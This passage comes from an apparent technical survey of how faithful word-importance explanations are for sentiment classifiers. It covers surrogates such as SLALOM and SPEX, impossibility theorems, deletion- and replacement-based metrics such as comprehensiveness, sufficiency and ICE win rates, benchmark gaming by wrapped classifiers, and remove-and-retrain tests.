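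Another example, which appears among the results on artificial data, gives a four-layer BERT's log-odds for five short texts:

| Text | Log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

An additive model that matches the first four rows must give the second "perfect" a weight of 0, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". The average of 2.5 and −2.6 is −0.05, which is almost exactly right.

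There is less evidence of this kind for real reviews. In one illustration, Leemann and colleagues joined two texts and ran them through a BERT classifier trained on IMDb. The log-odds of the joined text did not equal the sum of the two separate log-odds, although they did for a naive Bayes classifier.

### A value and an importance for each word

If transformers average, an explanation could report what each word contributes to the average and how heavily it counts. Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t):

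log-odds = Σᵢ αᵢ × v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = e^s(tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^s(tⱼ)

The value is the log-odds of the word on its own, and the importance determines how much weight it gets in company. Here are three invented words:

| Word | Value | Importance | e^importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | +3 | 2 | 7.39 |
| dull | −2 | 1 | 2.72 |
| the | +0.5 | −2 | 0.14 |

A text with "superb" and "dull" has log-odds of (7.39 × 3 − 2.72 × 2) / (7.39 + 2.72) = 1.66. Adding "the", which has a mildly positive value of 0.5, lowers the log-odds to 1.64 because 0.5 is below the weighted average of the other two words. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern in a real review, where "the" had a positive value but very low importance.

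To rank words, they combine the two numbers into v × e^s, which they derive as the effect of fading a word out slightly. The derivation leaves out F, the log-odds of the whole text. The effect is proportional to (v − F) × e^s, which is negative for "the" in this example, while v × e^s is positive.

SLALOM also cannot account for the positive meaning of "not bad" if both words are negative alone. It scores a text as a weighted average of its words' values, and an average always lies between the lowest and highest values. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the meaning of phrases.

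SLALOM was tested on real reviews by deleting up to ten random tokens and comparing the predicted change in the classifier's output with the actual change. The more accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, LRP. LIME and Kernel SHAP did about as well as LRP. Part of SLALOM's advantage may come from how it is fitted. This version is fitted to copies of the text with at most five deletions, which resemble the test cases, while Kernel SHAP must also fit nearly empty texts.

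SLALOM is better than SHAP at predicting the size of a change in the classifier's output, but no better at finding the words that matter most. Leemann and colleagues deleted the highest-scored tokens first from IMDb reviews and measured how far the prediction fell, with higher numbers better. Averaged over two-layer versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, SLALOM scored 0.866, SHAP 0.868 and LIME 0.731. LIME's average is low because it scored 0.479 on GPT-2, though on BERT it was close behind the others.

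The two scores can still be useful for finding errors. Leemann and colleagues listed the tokens with high importance for a BERT classifier in 15 IMDb reviews. Several words that are not obviously negative, including "somehow", "maybe" and "surprised", had strongly negative values. They changed a review's label from positive to negative with four small edits, such as adding some of these words, that left its content essentially the same. They built this example by hand, so it does not show how often such edits work.

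### Scores for combinations of words

A more direct way to handle "not bad" is to give the pair its own score. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from their combination. SPEX can report the two words as an interaction.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. A 300-word review has about 45,000 pairs and 4.5 million triples. SPEX relies on most of them having almost no effect. Its surrogate is a sum of terms, each tied to a set of words and switching between plus and minus depending on whether an odd or even number of those words are masked:

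estimated output = Σ over chosen sets T of (−1)^(number of masked words in T) × coefficient of T

To find the sets of words that matter, SPEX runs the classifier on designed patterns of masks. Each pattern mixes many coefficients, but if only a few are large, most mixtures contain at most one large coefficient. Shifting the masks changes the sign of that coefficient in a way that depends on its words, so SPEX can identify the words from the sign changes, using a method from error-correcting codes. This takes 31,488 runs for a review of 93 to 215 words.

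Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate predicts when words are masked at random. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse than that. In the "not bad" example, the best additive surrogate has an R² of 0.35, and adding a term for the pair raises it to 1.

They tested a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on 152 reviews from IMDb and 8 from SST, with 20 reviews in each of eight length groups. Five of the groups show the trend:

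| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

A linear regression fitted to the same kind of random masks gives about the best result possible on this test with one score per word. Its result was within 0.01 of LIME's in every group, so the gap between LIME and SPEX is a fair estimate of what additive scores fail to capture here. In shorter reviews, most of that gap comes from pairs of words. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, a method that scores all words and pairs reached 0.90.

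The perfect result for the shortest reviews is less impressive than it looks, because SPEX had more than enough runs to test every masked version. An 11-word review has only 2,048 masked versions, and SPEX's budget at that length was 16,128 runs. Its surrogates for reviews of 8 to 15 words also had 370 terms on average, far more than the number of words, compared with 82 for the longest reviews.

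For "not bad", Shapley values give each word the same score as the best additive surrogate does. Only the constant differs, and this lowers R² from 0.35 for the surrogate to −0.31 for SHAP. SHAP's low R² therefore does not mean that Shapley values rank words badly.

In these results, a high R² means that the surrogate accurately predicts the classifier's behaviour on randomly masked reviews. Masking replaces about half of the words with a token for unknown words, so almost no masked version of a 500-word review keeps more than 300 of its words. A high R² therefore does not show that the surrogate can predict the effect of changing one word in the intact review, and it is not evidence about the classifier's internal steps.

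Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the computation needed by using the observation that if a set of three words matters, for example, its pairs usually do too. They took the most important sets of words for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and removed one word at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the most important.

Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the classifier's outputs on randomly masked texts, converts them into the kind of terms SPEX uses, and keeps the largest. On 20 IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words, it matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the classifier runs and was about three times as fast overall. About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy.

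Butler and colleagues confirmed with artificial functions that ProxySPEX does worse when a combination matters but its parts do not. They also concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores. A developer can take in ten highlighted words at a glance but not 200 overlapping combinations, so a later step has to select or group them, which can introduce more errors.

### Two classifiers with the same score

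The results so far concern how well scores predict outputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user who sees only the scores can tell how a model would respond to a change in its input. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness (the scores sum to the difference in output from the baseline) and linearity (if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function). Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

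The core of the argument can be shown with a single feature whose baseline is 0 and whose actual value is 1. In classifier A, the log-odds rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and they keep rising beyond that. In classifier B, they rise from 0 to 1.5 when the feature reaches 0.75, fall to 1 when it reaches 1, and keep falling. The log-odds change by 1 overall in both classifiers, so under completeness the feature's score is 1 in both. However, a small increase in the feature above 1 raises the log-odds in A and lowers them in B.

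Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any behaviour near the actual input and any score, they construct a model that has both, by adjusting its outputs farther away. They then consider a user who must decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present, each for the least favourable model. For every way of using the score, they prove that

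specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the score and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. A rule that detects the second behaviour at least 90% of the time can be right about the first at most 10% of the time in the worst case. The score therefore cannot guarantee better results than guessing unless the user knows something more about the model.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously near its actual value, that the baseline includes values outside that range, and that the class of models is flexible enough to contain the constructed examples, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The result is relevant to integrated gradients on text because embeddings are continuous, but in that setting it concerns small changes to an embedding vector, and most such changes don't correspond to any word.

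The proof does not cover words that are either present or absent, but two classifiers can still give such a word the same score and respond in opposite ways when it is deleted. In the running example, the Shapley value of "bad", −0.25, is the average of its effect on the log-odds when "not" is absent (−2) and when "not" is present (+1.5). A second classifier could have these two effects swapped. "Bad" would again get −0.25, but deleting it from "not bad" would raise the log-odds by 2 instead of lowering them by 1.5.

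Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether guarantees that fail in the worst case might still hold for most models that people train. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying the direction of a feature's effect and whether the model was sensitive to the feature. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the datasets was text, and single pixels are a poor analogy for words because one word can reverse the meaning of a review.

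They propose querying the model directly instead. This can take many runs when features are continuous. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs give an over 90% chance of detecting a sensitive model. Swapping an actor's name in a review takes only one run per replacement.

### Whether a score can be a faithful summary

One score per word is a summary, so failing to predict the effect of every possible change does not by itself make it unfaithful. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that some different models will always share the same attributions, because attributions are summaries. But they argue that the shared scores can hide exactly the difference the user wants to know about.

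We can test this reply using Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, under which scores are faithful to the extent that they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions. Leave-one-out scores exactly predict the effect of deleting any single word but not of deleting "not" and "bad" together, whereas Shapley values correctly predict the effect of deleting both but not of deleting either one alone.

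So the reply works for a score presented with a statement of what it measures, but not for the usual display of highlighted words, where readers have to guess whether the colours show the effect of deleting one word, the effect of deleting several, or an average over many masked texts.

How much a summary loses also depends on its use. In long reviews, LIME's scores predict about 60% of the variation in the classifier's output under random masking. That may be enough to see which words generally push the output up or down, but it is weak support for a claim that one particular edit would change the label. SHAP's scores did as well as SLALOM's at ordering words for deletion but failed badly at predicting outputs under random masks, so they can rank words well while poorly estimating the size of their effects.

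The SPEX results also do not clearly meet Madsen and colleagues' condition that training must prepare the model for the altered inputs. A classifier fine-tuned on intact reviews may respond to a review with half its words replaced by unknown-word tokens in ways that have little to do with how it classifies a normal review. A surrogate could predict those responses accurately and still explain the classifier's decision on the original review poorly.

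A summary of one classifier may also fail to describe its retrained copies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores sum to the output. Suppose "Morgan" and "Freeman" nearly always occur together, and equally accurate classifiers rely on one or the other depending on the training run. A ranking that matches each classifier changes from run to run, a fixed ranking is wrong about some of the classifiers, and a ranking that ties the two words is not complete. This conflict does not arise for a single trained classifier, but a developer who retrains it needs to compute the scores again.

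## Tests that delete or replace words

The usual way to check a list of word scores is to remove the highest-scored words from the review and run the classifier again. If the prediction barely changes, the highest scores may have gone to the wrong words. These tests need little compute and no human judgement, but the results depend heavily on how the tester removes the words and how the classifier handles the remaining text.

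### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues introduced the two standard measures in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark that also contains rationales marked by people. Both measures start from a rationale, normally the top-scored words, and follow the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

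sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, but the figures below follow the definition above unless otherwise noted.

Suppose the rationale for the bag-of-words classifier's prediction on the review "dull plot, wonderful acting" is the word "wonderful". Removing it lowers the probability of positive from 0.646 to 0.182, so comprehensiveness is 0.46. Keeping only that word raises the probability to 0.90, so sufficiency is −0.25. Sufficiency is negative because "dull" no longer lowers the probability. In the glowing review with log-odds of 5, the comprehensiveness of "wonderful" is only about 0.05.

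A list of scores doesn't determine how many words belong in the rationale, so the benchmark repeats each test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. When the changes are deletions, the tester adds up the scores of the deleted words and compares the sum with the actual fall in the output:

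infidelity = average of (sum of deleted words' scores − actual fall)²

A lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation, but which explanation scores lower can depend on which words the tester deletes. In the "not bad" example, if the tester deletes one word at a time, the leave-one-out scores (+3 and +1.5) have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values (+1.25 and −0.25) have 3.06. If a third of the tests delete both words together, the infidelity is 4.08 for leave-one-out and 2.04 for the Shapley values.

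### What the empty text adds

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The classifier gives this text a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability falls to 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06.

That looks excellent, but the classifier gives 0.50 to an empty text, so a rationale with no words at all would have a sufficiency of only 0.28. Basu and Chakraborty therefore measure how much of the distance from the empty text to the full text the rationale preserves:

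share retained = (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

The two words retain 79% of the signal. If the classifier had given 0.75 to the empty text, an empty rationale would have had a sufficiency of 0.03, which is better than the two words' sufficiency.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, had already proposed this correction and a matching one for comprehensiveness. They found the problem in a classifier that detects personal attacks in comments. The classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment looked almost perfectly sufficient.

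### The out-of-distribution objection

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, masked words in the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", from an SST-2 review, in order of their integrated gradients scores. The classifier initially rated the phrase 99.1% positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the rating to 71.7%, but masking more words raised it to 86.0% and then 94.8%. When they deleted the words instead, only "words" was left, and the classifier rated it 94.6% positive.

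A one-word text like this is an out-of-distribution input, since the classifier learned from whole reviews. Researchers had often objected that a tester cannot tell whether the probability fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this version of the objection is too weak, because for one trained model it is clear that replacing the words changed the output.

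Hase and colleagues' own objection is that readers expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and it may not. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. If the test replaces a word with the mask token, every score depends on the model's output for a lone mask, which never occurred in the sentiment training data. That output depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. For example, if the model gives "superb" 0.95 and the lone mask 0.50, the comprehensiveness of "superb" is 0.45. If another training run gives the mask 0.90, the comprehensiveness is 0.05, although both models give "superb" 0.95.

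This seems right about how people read the scores, although the scores still correctly describe what this model does with masked text.

Hase and colleagues address this problem by also training the classifier on partly masked texts, which changes the classifier under study. Other researchers change the test instead of the classifier.

### Random words as a baseline: the ICE study

If strange inputs upset the classifier, they should do so whichever words the tester removes. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each rationale with random sets of the same number of tokens:

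1. Keep the top-scored 20% of tokens and compute the share of the signal retained.
2. Do the same for 50 random sets of tokens.
3. Report the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the rationale beats.

They used two removal rules. Deletion keeps only the chosen tokens. Replacement fills the gaps with text from other examples, after filtering out words that indicate a label. In their illustration, the rationale "gorgeous" and "seductive" beats 46 of 50 random sets under deletion, a win rate of 92%. Under replacement, the gaps contain words such as "slow" and "familiar", and the win rate is 44%.

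The study covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two scoring methods, attention weights averaged over all layers and heads, and gradients. It used 500 examples from each of four English datasets. These are the win rates, in percent, on the two sentiment datasets:

| Model | SST-2: attention, deletion | SST-2: attention, replacement | SST-2: gradient, deletion | IMDb: attention, deletion | IMDb: attention, replacement | IMDb: gradient, deletion |
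| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 91.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 75.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 56.1 | 47.4 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 53.9 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

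On single sentences, attention was only slightly better than random words for most models, and gradients were worse than random words for five of the seven. On whole reviews, both methods were clearly better than random words for Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama 3.2.

The results also depended on whether words were deleted or replaced. On SST-2, replacement gave lower attention win rates than deletion for six models, by up to 8.8 points. On IMDb, it gave higher rates for four models, including an increase of 22.8 points for Llama 3.1. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while replacement preserves its length. The largest difference they found between the two methods was 44 points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

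Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50%. They report 18 such cases among 56 deletion results, and nine of the 18 are on SST-2 or IMDb. The term is too strong for most of these results. Only two fall below 40%, the stricter cut-off in the paper's colour-coded chart, and neither is on sentiment data. These are gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and for DeepSeek on the news-topic dataset AG News (39.1%). Among the attention results with replacement text, GPT-2 on IMDb is also below that cut-off, at 38.3%.

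Four of the nine sentiment results may be indistinguishable from chance, which is a win rate of 50%. The paper reports few confidence intervals, but one, for a win rate of 34.2% on German text, runs from 28.7% to 39.7%. If the intervals for those four results are about as wide, they include 50%.

The 50% line is also slightly too strict for very short texts, because ties count as losses. If each word of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is one token, there are only ten possible pairs, so about five of the 50 random sets are identical to the rationale. The highest win rate is then about 90%, and a randomly chosen pair wins at most 45% of the time. Such ties are rare in a twenty-word sentence, which has 4,845 possible sets of four words.

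Some individual texts showed clear failures. For Llama 3.1 on "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method gave "a" the highest score and lost to every random set under both removal rules. Basu and Chakraborty treat this as a case with an independently known outcome because the adjectives carry the sentiment, but that is a judgement about plausibility. The 0% win rate is better evidence because it comes from the model.

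### How far the win rates can be trusted

GPT-2 could barely classify sentiment. In a separate check with five prompts on SST-2, its accuracy ranged from 52% to 74%, where guessing would give about 50%. With one of the IMDb prompts, its accuracy was 2%. Across the five SST-2 prompts, the attention win rate varied from 43.4% to 72.7%, a wider spread than among the seven models in the table.

The 20% cut-off also matters. On German sentiment data with GPT-2, gradients beat attention when the rationale contained 10% of the tokens (54.5% against 47.2%), but attention beat gradients at 50% (66.6% against 42.0%). Averaging over several rationale sizes avoids relying on one arbitrary choice but hides such reversals.

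Other removal rules would have given very different results. In a test on 100 SST-2 sentences with GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted but 12.9% when they were replaced with the unknown-word token. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the lower rate to degenerate outputs on masked text. If the outputs hardly varied, ties would have lowered the win rate further.

They also tested BERT, this time counting how often a rationale beat random words by a statistically significant margin. On SST-2, LIME's rationales did so for 11.4% of sentences, while those from integrated gradients, attention and gradients never did. On IMDb, rationales from gradients did so for 57.4% of reviews and those from attention for 33.2%, while those from LIME and integrated gradients never did. A method's success on sentences is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed on long reviews.

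Because the rationale stays in the text, the win rate tests only whether the chosen words are enough, not whether deleting them would change the label.

Random words are also a weak baseline. A method that highlighted every adjective without using the model would probably beat them on film reviews. A high win rate therefore shows that the chosen words carry information the model can use, but not that the method chose them based on the model's behavior.

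The paper's abstract reports "zero correlation with human plausibility", based on results from e-SNLI. The overlap between a rationale and the words people marked was unrelated to the win rate for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral (all correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value). This may not hold for film reviews, where more obvious words make it easier for rationales to match what people mark.

### Soft perturbation with equal amounts of text

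Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat every word as either in the rationale or out of it. In 2024, Zhao and Shan applied soft versions of these measures to language models. In soft sufficiency, a word's score, scaled between 0 and 1, is its probability of staying in the text, so a word with a score of 0.9 stays in nine of ten tests on average. In soft comprehensiveness, the score is the probability that the word is removed.

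Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can do better under this design just by giving every word a higher score. For Llama on IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores got 0.132 on the soft version of sufficiency, where higher is better, and integrated gradients got 0.089. Most of that advantage may have come from the extra words.

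The π-Soft metrics raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25. The first keeps 2.1 words on average and the second 1.55. With a target of 0.7, the first method's scores stay the same, and the second's are raised to the power ½, which makes them identical to the first's. The corrected test therefore gives both methods the same result, since they differed only in scale.

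Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They measure how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens moves, relative to the effect of blanking out the entire text. Higher scores are better on both measures.

All eight methods tested beat random scores on the sufficiency version, for both Llama and Mistral on both SST-2 and IMDb. The margin was small for Llama on SST-2, where random scores got 0.549 and the methods got 0.562 to 0.594.

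In the comprehensiveness version, random scores beat all seven established methods on SST-2 for both models. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, and only for Llama (0.315 against 0.312). Results on IMDb were mixed. Attention beat random scores for both models, while integrated gradients did so only for Mistral.

Huang and Chan report that methods generally beat random scores only when π is above 0.5. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether this is because the model needs more context to do the task or because the methods misorder the top words. Either way, the SST-2 results are a reason to doubt any ranking of methods that leaves out a random baseline.

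Equalising the amount of text makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't resolve the out-of-distribution objection. In Huang and Chan's formula, each trial either keeps a word's vector or sets it to zero, so the model still receives texts with missing words, and the removal is gradual only when averaged over 15 trials. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text.

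### When the criteria disagree

Even a perfect removal rule would not remove the conflict between measures that Shanklin and colleagues proved. Their example has four features, here called words A to D. The full text has a probability of 1.00. Deleting A alone lowers it by 0.60, B by 0.15, C by 0.10 and D by 0.05. Three explanations score the words differently, and the rationale consists of the two highest-scored words:

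| Scores for A, B, C, D | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B, C | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C, D | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The scores in the top row match the effects of single deletions exactly, so their infidelity is 0. But A and B alone give a probability of only 0.05, so they are a poor rationale by sufficiency. This low probability also gives C and D their high comprehensiveness, since removing C and D leaves only A and B.

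The conflict arises when words raise the probability only in combination, even without negation. In this example, adding a word never lowers the probability.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, had tried to settle which measure to trust. For each dataset and classifier, they built 8,000 pairs of explanations, one from a real method (LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or integrated gradients) and one with random scores. They then counted how often each measure preferred the real one. These are the results for BERT:

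| Measure | SST: real one preferred | IMDb: real one preferred | Model runs per IMDb review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4% | 80.4% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0% | 79.3% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with output as words are added | 75.9% | 75.8% | 193 |
| Correlation of scores with output as words are removed | 65.5% | 68.1% | 193 |
| Share of words removed before the label flips | 65.2% | 72.0% | 79 |
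| Whether removing the top word flips the label | 14.8% | 6.1% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues concluded that researchers should always adopt comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and needed little computation. The measure that checks whether removing one word flips the label did badly, mainly because this rarely happens, so most pairs of explanations tie.

This check is useful because a measure that cannot distinguish real explanations from random ones is worthless. But it relies on the real methods being more faithful than random scores, and the SST-2 results from 2026 cast doubt on that for language models. It also somewhat favours deletion tests, because LIME and leave-one-out themselves choose words by deleting text.

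Beating random scores also does not show which of two real methods is better. Chan and colleagues compared four explanations of a convolutional network's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked leave-one-out first and LIME last, but ranking by the share of words removed before the label flips reversed those two positions.

Shanklin and colleagues argue, in response to studies of this kind, that a reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Comprehensiveness is more relevant to a developer who wants the smallest edit that changes a label, while sufficiency is more relevant to someone deciding whether a short extract can stand in for a whole review. Chan and colleagues' results support preferring these two measures over noisier ones, but not averaging them into a single score.

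### Comparing classifiers

Researchers have also used deletion tests to rank classifiers, assuming that a model with higher scores is easier to interpret. Crothers and colleagues compared BERT with RoBERTa by masking words in order of their integrated gradients scores until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of words masked. A text whose label never changes contributes zero.

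On SST-2, BERT and RoBERTa had similar accuracy and similar fidelity (49.1% and 45.5%). For both models, about 35% of the texts kept their label no matter how many words were removed. These texts lower the fidelity score even when the explanation is good.

The large difference appeared on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. BERT's fidelity was 30.4% and RoBERTa's was 11.8%, although their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances the classes, were similar (90.3 and 90.7). RoBERTa's label never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. The figures imply that, among comments whose label did change, RoBERTa needed only about 16% of the words masked and BERT about 67%, so RoBERTa's lower score came entirely from the comments whose label never changed.

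Most of these comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues argue that RoBERTa's stability may be desirable, because it resembles resistance to an attacker who edits the text. They accept such tests for comparing explanations of one model but not for comparing different models. Their sentiment results alone would support this only weakly, since the gap on SST-2 was under four points.

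Carton and colleagues found that rationales marked by people were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests on five of six datasets, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model. Scores also kept changing during RoBERTa's training after its accuracy had settled, so they may not be comparable even between two versions of one classifier.

### Optimising for the test

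Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can raise the scores without improving any explanation. They put a wrapper around a BERT classifier of film reviews:

1. A second BERT model learns to recognise whether a text is an intact review, a rationale alone or a review without its rationale.
2. For an intact review, the wrapper passes on the original classifier's output.
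3. For a rationale alone, it outputs a probability of 1 for the predicted class.
4. For a review without its rationale, it outputs 0 for that class.

For attention-based rationales containing 10% of the words, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's F1 score on intact reviews stayed at 92.4. The wrapper also raised the comprehensiveness of random rationales from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without the wrapper.

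The wrapped classifier is technically a different model, and removing the rationale from a review does change its output. The scores are therefore correct about its behaviour on edited texts, but they are no evidence of how it labels intact reviews, which is what users want explained. The trick is a danger mainly when a benchmark scores a model and its explanations together, and less so when several methods explain a fixed model whose developer did not have the test in mind.

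An explanation method can also optimize the test score directly, as Hase and colleagues did by searching for the words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Across six text datasets and with equal computing budgets, their local search was the only method that consistently beat trying random sets of words and keeping the best. It beat the second-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. This search is the right method if faithfulness only means a good score on that measure, but under a broader definition it may not be, because it may find words that make the classifier behave oddly on edited text. For this reason, Hase and colleagues also wanted the classifier to train on such text.

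*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate network to produce the scores. The network first learns to imitate explanations from existing methods, filtered by ten faithfulness metrics, and then learns to make its scores correlate with the effects of removing words. On IMDb, when evaluated with the same ten metrics, its average rank among nine methods was 2.3 for an LSTM, an older recurrent network, and 2.1 for a transformer. The next-best methods averaged 3.3 and 3.6.

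A method trained and filtered on ten metrics should do well on them, so these ranks are weak evidence that it would pass a different test. LIME and Kernel SHAP were also at a disadvantage because they got only 10 samples per text, while LIME often uses thousands.

Guo and colleagues prove that one explanation is optimal on all ten metrics, but only if words can be given scores that, when summed over the removed words, rank every possible removal by its effect. No such scores exist in Shanklin and colleagues' example. Deleting A alone has the largest effect, followed by B, C and D, so the scores must follow the same order. A and B would then have a larger total than C and D, but removing C and D together has a larger effect than removing A and B. The proof therefore does not cover classifiers in which words interact like this.

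### When human rationales score badly

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the model, so the words people mark as evidence may not score well on them. Carton and colleagues tested human rationales on six datasets, including SST and a set of 2,000 long film reviews. For SST, they used ratings of individual phrases to build rationales containing all the strongly positive or negative phrases, which make up about a third of the words.

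When only the rationale was kept, RoBERTa's confidence in its original label on SST fell by about 0.15 on average, and its accuracy also fell. The deleted two thirds of each sentence contained no strong opinion but evidently still affected the model's predictions.

Comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5 on all six datasets. These scores are better than they sound, because a two-label classifier with no useful information left should output a probability near 0.5, so removing even a perfect rationale would lower the probability by only about 0.5. Human rationales had far lower comprehensiveness for logistic regression and random forests.

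Carton and colleagues also dropped random words from the human rationales to see how quickly the scores fell. On SST and the long reviews, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell quickly, which suggests that the rationales were redundant. A few of the marked words were enough to support the label, whether they stayed in the rationale or were returned to the rest of the review.

A good rationale can score low on comprehensiveness when a long review contains redundant evidence. The annotators of the 2,000 film reviews did not have to mark all the evidence, and they marked only 11% of the words. If a reviewer praises a film in ten places and an annotator marks three, the other seven can still lead the classifier to call the review positive after the marked words are deleted. Comprehensiveness may then be low only because the annotator left evidence unmarked, even if the classifier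 relied on every marked word.

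## Tests that retrain the classifier

Deletion tests are hard to interpret partly because the classifier was not trained on reviews with missing words. One remedy is to train a classifier on such reviews, but the test may then evaluate explanations of a different classifier from the one a developer wants to explain.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a test for image classifiers called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

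1. Train a classifier and use an attribution method to score the words in every training and test review.
2. Replace the top 10% of words in each review with the mask token, which keeps the review's length the same.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training reviews and measure its performance on the masked test reviews.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the top 20%, 30% and so on.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen words and compare the two curves.

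If the method finds the words that carry the sentiment, masking them should lower performance faster than masking random words. Each point on a curve requires training a new classifier, and both studies trained five per point because results vary between training runs.

### How two synonyms can hide a correct ranking

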